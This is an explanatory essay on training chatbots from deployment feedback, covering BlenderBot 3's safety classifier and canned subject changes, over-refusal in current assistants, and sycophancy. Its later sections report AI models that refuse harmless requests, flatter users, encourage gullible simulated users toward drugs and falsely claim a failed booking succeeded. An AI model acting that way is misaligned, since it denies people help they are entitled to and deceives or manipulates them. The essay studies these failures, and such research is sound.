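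A model can also learn almost continuously from its users. *Interactive Training* (2025) demonstrates this with NeuralOS, which imitates a computer's operating system by generating the next screen image when someone moves the mouse or presses a key. Its developers first trained it for two months on interactions generated by a program. Over the next 14 days, they collected 746 sessions from real users, added them to the ongoing training, and repeatedly replaced the public version with the latest one. NeuralOS came much closer than BlenderBot 3 to what many people imagined in 2022, a chatbot that would change as they used it. But NeuralOS predicts screen images, which gives users far less room than a conversation would to teach it insults or conspiracy theories.

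## Training the model to change the subject only when it should

BlenderBot 3's filter could replace an offensive draft only if it detected the offence, and it missed many such drafts in conversations with the public. ParlAI's researchers retrained the safety classifier on its original datasets plus messages from the deployment that crowdworkers had labelled. Its F1 score on unsafe messages from the deployment rose from 51.42 to 98.44 out of 100. The score barely changed on three of the original datasets, but fell from 86.21 to 78.71 on the fourth, which contained messages crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier.

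The jump on the deployment data exaggerates the improvement because the old classifier had already filtered that data. Suppose the model drafted 1,000 unsafe replies and the old classifier blocked 900 of them. Only the other 100 would appear in the conversations, so the old classifier would score 0% when tested on them, although it had caught 90% of all the unsafe replies. If a new classifier caught 98 of those 100 and still blocked the other 900, it would score 98% on the deployment data, but the true improvement would be from 90% to 99.8%.

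The researchers point out this problem in a note to their results. The old classifier still scored well above zero, probably because crowdworkers had labelled users' messages too, and those stayed in the data whether or not the classifier flagged them. The new score is also surprisingly high for judgements that people often disagree on, perhaps because the test messages closely resembled the training messages.

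It's also impossible to tell from the deployment data whether the new classifier had become worse at catching what the old one used to block. It scored lower on messages written to fool a classifier, which is a reason to suspect that it had, at least for some disguised insults. The researchers describe performance on the older collections as similar, which is fair for three of the four.

### Changing the subject too often

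Even a better filter replaces a reply only after the model has written it. The researchers also wanted the model itself to write safe replies, so they returned to baked-in safety, which trains the model to change the subject when a conversation turns nasty.

Models with baked-in safety had changed the subject too often from the start. In their 2020 safety study, Xu and colleagues pre-trained a small model on Reddit threads after replacing many of the offensive examples with changes of subject. The model then changed the subject so often in friendly chat that its word overlap with human replies was 7.2 out of 100, compared with 15.3 for an ordinary model. Fine-tuning on pleasant conversations raised the overlap to 18.7 but undid the safety training, and a classifier flagged 13.2% of the model's replies to Reddit threads. The researchers fixed both problems by adding changes of subject to the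 fine-tuning data too. With enough of them, the classifier flagged 0.2% of replies, and word overlap was 18.6.

Tests on friendly chat can miss this fault. Xu and colleagues trained a larger, 2.7-billion-parameter version from scratch in the same way, and it changed the subject in only 0.4% of its replies to friendly chat. On Reddit threads it did so in 97.2% of replies, although the classifier flagged only 16.5% of what people had written at the same points. Yet people judged only 68.3% of its replies in the hostile test conversations acceptable, compared with 55.0% for a bot with no protection.

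One explanation is that the model had learned to change the subject when a conversation resembled Reddit, rather than when it was offensive. Its examples of changing the subject came from Reddit during pre-training, while its fine-tuning examples of ordinary replies came from crowdworkers' chats. The hostile test conversations were also chats between a crowdworker and a bot, so their similarity to the fine-tuning chats may have led the model to reply as usual.

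### Four changes to the training data

ParlAI's researchers ran their new experiments on the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, starting from the version they had already trained on the reward model's labels. They used the retrained safety classifier to find unsafe replies in the deployment data, and tried several ways of turning these into extra training examples.

The table illustrates them with an invented conversation. Training makes replies marked "good" more likely in that context, and the Cringe loss makes those marked "bad" less likely.

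| Change | Context | Reply in the new example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise unsafe replies | A user claims that everyone from Ohio is stupid | "They really are." | Bad |
| Add one canned reply | The same claim about Ohio | "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" | Good |
| Vary the canned reply | The same claim about Ohio | "Talking about Ohio in this context seems to be a sensitive subject", then the same question | Good |
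| Penalise canned replies in safe contexts | A user asks what to see on a weekend in Ohio | The same canned reply about Ohio | Bad |

To vary the canned reply, software picked out a name or other entity from the last message and inserted it into one of several templates. The model with the last change in the table trained on both these varied replies and the examples added by that change.

The researchers tested each model on conversations at four levels of hostility. At the lowest level, the original classifier had flagged nothing in the conversation. At the highest, it had flagged at least 5% of messages, and the reward model had also rejected BlenderBot 3's own reply at that point. The next table gives the share of replies at the highest level that the retrained classifier labeled safe, and two measures of quality across the deployment data.

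| Model | Safe replies in the most hostile contexts | Replies the reward model approved | Word overlap (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 | 64.2% | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Starting model, trained on reward-model labels | 59.8% | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| Unsafe replies penalised | 64.8% | 71.3% | 12.27 |
| One canned reply | 99.4% | 39.7% | 13.82 |
| Varied canned replies | 99.4% | 87.7% | 15.59 |
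| Varied replies, penalised in safe contexts | 99.6% | 90.4% | 17.18 |
| The same, with unsafe replies penalised too | 99.8% | 88.8% | 17.35 |

The starting model gave better replies than the original but was no safer in hostile conversations. The researchers suggest that safety was only one of many things the reward model had learned to judge, and that some of the replies it approved may have been unsafe.

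Penalising unsafe replies hardly helped, and it made the model worse at conversation. The researchers found that its output was often incoherent. If the model learns only that "They really are" is a bad answer to the claim about Ohio, it can lower the probability of those words without learning a sensible answer. The Cringe loss does promote an alternative to each penalised word, but alternatives that are individually likely don't necessarily form a sentence together.

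After training with one canned reply for changing the subject, the model used it far too often. Only 39.7% of the model's replies passed the reward model. If every change of subject failed and the other replies passed at the starting model's rate, the bot would have been changing the subject about 56% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the sentence appearing very often in the training data with little to connect it to any particular context. The model could therefore learn that the sentence was likely whatever the context.

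With varied replies, the model had to use the context to predict "Ohio". Approval recovered to 87.7%, but word overlap was still 1.89 points below the starting model's, about half the loss caused by the single canned reply. The researchers found that this model also overused canned replies. The approval rate probably didn't fully reflect this, because the reward model may have accepted a polite sentence that mentioned the topic.

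Penalising the canned reply in safe contexts brought approval back to 90.4% and word overlap to within 0.3 points of the starting model's, with no loss of safety. Until then, every example with a canned reply had shown the model when to use it. The model had also seen ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but nothing had directly discouraged it from treating, for example, a question about a weekend in Ohio as a sensitive subject. Penalising the unsafe replies as well made little further difference, and approval fell slightly.

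The safety scores could not show that a bot changed the subject too often, because one that did so every time would have scored close to 100%. Training on one canned reply and training on varied replies produced identical safety scores at all four levels of hostility, although the models' approval rates differed by 48 percentage points.

### How far to trust the result

The classifier that had picked out the unsafe training examples also scored the safety of these replies, and no person judged their safety. If the classifier failed to recognise some kind of insult, the model would not have learned to avoid it and the test would not have counted it. Xu and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a bot will appear perfect if researchers evaluate it with the same classifier it uses as a filter. They thought automatic scoring was reasonable for baked-in models, but they also paid people to judge those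 models in hostile conversations, and the results were much less impressive than the automatic ones.

The comparison between the canned-reply methods is more reliable than the 99.6% figure. Both measures of quality improved when the researchers varied the canned reply, and again when they penalised it in safe contexts. Even if the safety classifier misses some kinds of unsafe text, that would not explain these improvements.

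Meta's researchers do not appear to have used the method for the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x, since their account of its training mentions no canned replies. They therefore seem to have returned to baked-in safety only for the small models.

This also weakens the claim in the report's summary that BlenderBot 3x gives safer replies in challenging situations. The researchers break down results by hostility only for the small models. On the public page, both BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x kept the outside filter, with the retrained classifier.

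### Needless refusals in current assistants

Current assistants refuse requests more often than they change the subject, and researchers call a needless refusal an over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model trained more strongly to refuse violent requests may also refuse this one because it contains similar words.

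Some assistants have also relied heavily on one canned reply. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason and found that 72% were identical. Newer models gave more varied refusals and explained them.

OpenAI has since changed how it trains models to handle such requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older approach as teaching a model to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. This made the outcome depend too much on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for setting off a firework composition from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused the same request when slightly different wording made it sound suspicious.

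Their alternative, safe completion, judges the reply instead of the request. One reward model scores how well the reply follows the safety rules, and another scores how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and training rewards their product:

r = h × s

h is helpfulness and s is safety. If someone asks how thieves get into cars, detailed instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0 (these scores are made up). A one-line refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Training therefore favours the overview. If the question is harmless, a full answer can earn a reward close to 1, and refusing loses almost all of it. This has much the same effect as penalising BlenderBot's canned reply in safe contexts,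 but the model can also learn to give a partial answer and stay on the subject.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer than the other model when a request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe otherwise. Its largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

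The human judgements are better evidence. Reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without knowing which model had written each reply and without having seen OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's in 30%. ParlAI's researchers did not check their baked-in models this way.

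Some recent models rarely refuse harmless questions when tested without outside filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test on sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages. The model refused none of them when it had no standing instructions, and 0.34% when it had the instructions used on Anthropic's own chat site. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%.

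But the rate depends heavily on the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from real users, some of which may have warranted refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 harmless biology research prompts, five times each, and the model refused 91.7% of the time.

A filter outside the model can also refuse questions that the model would have answered. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 without production safeguards or standing instructions, the model refused only 0.01% of harmless requests. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the public version refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions in a test on rare diseases, while three other models refused none. Each refusal contained no text, which suggests that a filter stopped the request before the model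 wrote anything.

Anthropic adjusted those filters the following month. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the change cut biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85%, and that users should notice the difference when they ask about symptoms or lab results. Filters for other subjects still intervene often. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 tasks involving code but only 11 of 334 involving games.

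## When sincere feedback teaches the wrong behaviour

A filter for trolls is designed to remove feedback given in bad faith, but sincere feedback can also be bad training data. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister is being unreasonable about their mother's care, and gives it a thumbs-up when it warmly agrees. Her rating is honest, but if her sister had a point, training on that rating makes the chatbot a worse adviser.

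Developers can run into the same problem without asking for ratings if they judge a reply by what the user does next. Researchers call this signal implicit feedback, and one team tested it on BlenderBot 3's conversations.

### Learning from what people did next

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues labelled 3.1 million of the bot's messages, taken from the data Meta had released, as good or bad based only on what the user did next. Under their simplest rule, a message was good if the user replied at all. Other rules required a reply of at least five words, a reply of at least 20 words, or a reply that had at least five words and that existing classifiers judged positive or joyful.

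For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label before the user answered. They used it to rerank 20 candidate replies from the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, without retraining the chatbot. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the bot's ordinary ones in 100 or 200 conversations per rule, and a language model checked 200 replies for unwelcome traits. In the table, "lead" is the share of comparisons the new replies won minus the share they lost.

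| A message counts as good if the user's next message | Lead | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot 3) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| exists | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| has at least 5 words and is positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| has at least 5 words and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

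Pang and colleagues conclude that optimising for longer conversations can make a bot more controversial or unfriendly. Their results support only part of this. Most of the increase in controversy comes from the first rule, which produced 49 controversial replies out of 200 instead of 34, and that is borderline evidence. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, could easily be chance. The researchers tested only the leads for statistical significance. "Longer conversations" is also a loose description, because every rule in the table is based only on the next message. The researchers also tried to predict how much more the user would write and how many more turns the user would take, but their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, and the researchers dropped those rules.

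The choice of rule mattered, though. The "exists" rule produced 49 controversial replies and the "joyful" rule 17, a gap far too large to be chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that a controversial remark may provoke people into answering. Someone who writes back "how can you say that?" is sincere, but the rule counts the remark that upset them as a success. Rewarding joy also has a drawback, since a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about injustice or someone's terrible day.

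### The GPT-4o update

A bot can also win approval by flattering people and agreeing with them when it shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

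OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought that users' ratings had probably made the shift worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. How much the ratings contributed is unknown, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without them.

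The update had scored well on OpenAI's prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will naturally do well in a trial that counts them.

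OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

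### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training can produce a lot of flattery even when people only slightly prefer it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot against a reward model built from people's preferences.

In the simplest case, a user states a false belief, and replies differ only in whether they agree with it or correct it. Before this training, the model agrees in a share p of its replies. When people compare the two kinds of reply, they prefer the agreeing one in a share q of cases. Shapira and colleagues' result then reduces to

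p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × (q / (1 − q))^β

where p′ is the share of agreeing replies after training and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and people prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. With β = 1, agreement rises to 27%. With β = 5 it reaches 65%, and with β = 10 about 94%. The people giving feedback leaned only slightly towards agreement, but the training applied their lean over and over.

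If q is 50%, the share of agreeing replies doesn't change. If q is below 50%, training makes the model more willing to correct people. Training also has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with. Real replies differ in many other ways, which complicates the result, and a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

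Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the simple case, the penalty exactly cancels people's preference for agreement. But developers would need a reliable way to recognise when a reply endorses a false belief, which is hard across everything people ask.

### Models that targeted susceptible users

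A model could also learn which users reward bad advice. In late 2024, before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, as described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one set of conversations, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. The researchers report that models also learned to target users through other kinds of hints.

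In another set, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the chatbot began talking people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the therapy conversations, adding ordinary safety data hardly helped, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training set. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

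Language models played all of these users, and the researchers had chosen situations where they expected manipulation to earn good ratings. The experiments therefore show that training on ratings can teach a model to manipulate users if some of them reward it, but they can't show how many real people do.

### What real users have rewarded since

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. Conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average when they risked distorting someone's beliefs, or when the person handed over a moral judgement or a personal decision to Claude. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways that went against their own values, often because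 they already regretted what they had done. In one typical case, a person sent a message Claude had written and then felt that it wasn't really theirs.

People seem able to mark down bad advice once they recognise it, but they often rate a reply before they find out how the advice turned out. Sharma and colleagues could not show that users preferred the risky replies to better ones, because nobody had rated the alternatives. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a risk of severe distortion of beliefs. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to choose among up to 32 replies did not change the share of risky ones much, so it did not share the bias of the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

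In a live experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated its replies higher and were about half a point more willing to use it again, but about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user almost no matter what. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed political questions with one of the four versions. They were least satisfied with the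 accuracy-first version, rating it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary version.

The most flattering version gave in to pressure far more often than the ordinary one, but their ratings did not differ significantly, perhaps because the ordinary version already flattered people as much as they liked. The accuracy-first version may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects.

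Meta has also trained directly on its users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can put on replies from the company's assistant, Meta AI. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness, which describes the milder version more fairly.

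People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and one user who typed gibberish got a farewell every time. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. *WildReward* (2026) describes the same problem in WildChat, where some users who sincerely wanted an answer complained when a model correctly refused a sensitive request.

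### Why a troll filter misses this

Ju and colleagues' user-level filters treat users as reliable when their labels fit the pattern in everyone else's. Suppose seven in ten users like flattering replies, three in ten would rather be corrected, and all ten rate honestly. The filter's classifier learns to predict a thumbs-up for flattery. The seven users' ratings match its predictions, so they look reliable and the other three look like trolls. If the filter drops those three, the preference for flattery in the training data rises from 70% to 100%.

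In practice people rate many kinds of replies, so most of the three would probably agree with the predictions often enough to stay. But nothing would cause the filter to remove any of the seven. The extra rule Meta used for BlenderBot 3x wouldn't help either, because it targeted users who sent unsafe messages, and people who enjoy being told they are right rarely have a reason to send them.

A more useful check than approval would compare the reply with, for example, the facts or what happened after the person took the advice. Using paid raters only partly solves the problem, since they may like agreement too.

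### Choosing a better signal

Conversations with the public can still be useful for training. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Meta's researchers relied mainly on what people asked a model to change. By their count, 26.5% of users' messages in WildChat tried again with feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise. A user who writes "add some statistics" identifies a specific improvement, while one who gives a thumbs-up does not.

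The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways, one using rewrites based on these follow-up messages and the other using a reward model that accounted for each person's past preferences. Ten people each then compared replies at 50 points in real conversations. They preferred the retrained models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

The gains depended heavily on checking the feedback. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original reply, along with other low-quality examples. With these checks, the first method improved the model's score in an automatic test on WildChat conversations by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 without them. Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

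Feedback can be even safer when answers are either right or wrong, because flattery can't improve a score on a test with fixed answers. In another experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without giving the correction. Training on the revised solutions raised the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

The results from ordinary conversations are less reassuring on this point. The main automatic test used a language model to estimate how the user would rate each reply, and the researchers did not measure flattery. Learning each person's preferences is useful when someone likes short answers, but it could also teach the model to keep agreeing with someone who has always liked being told they are right.
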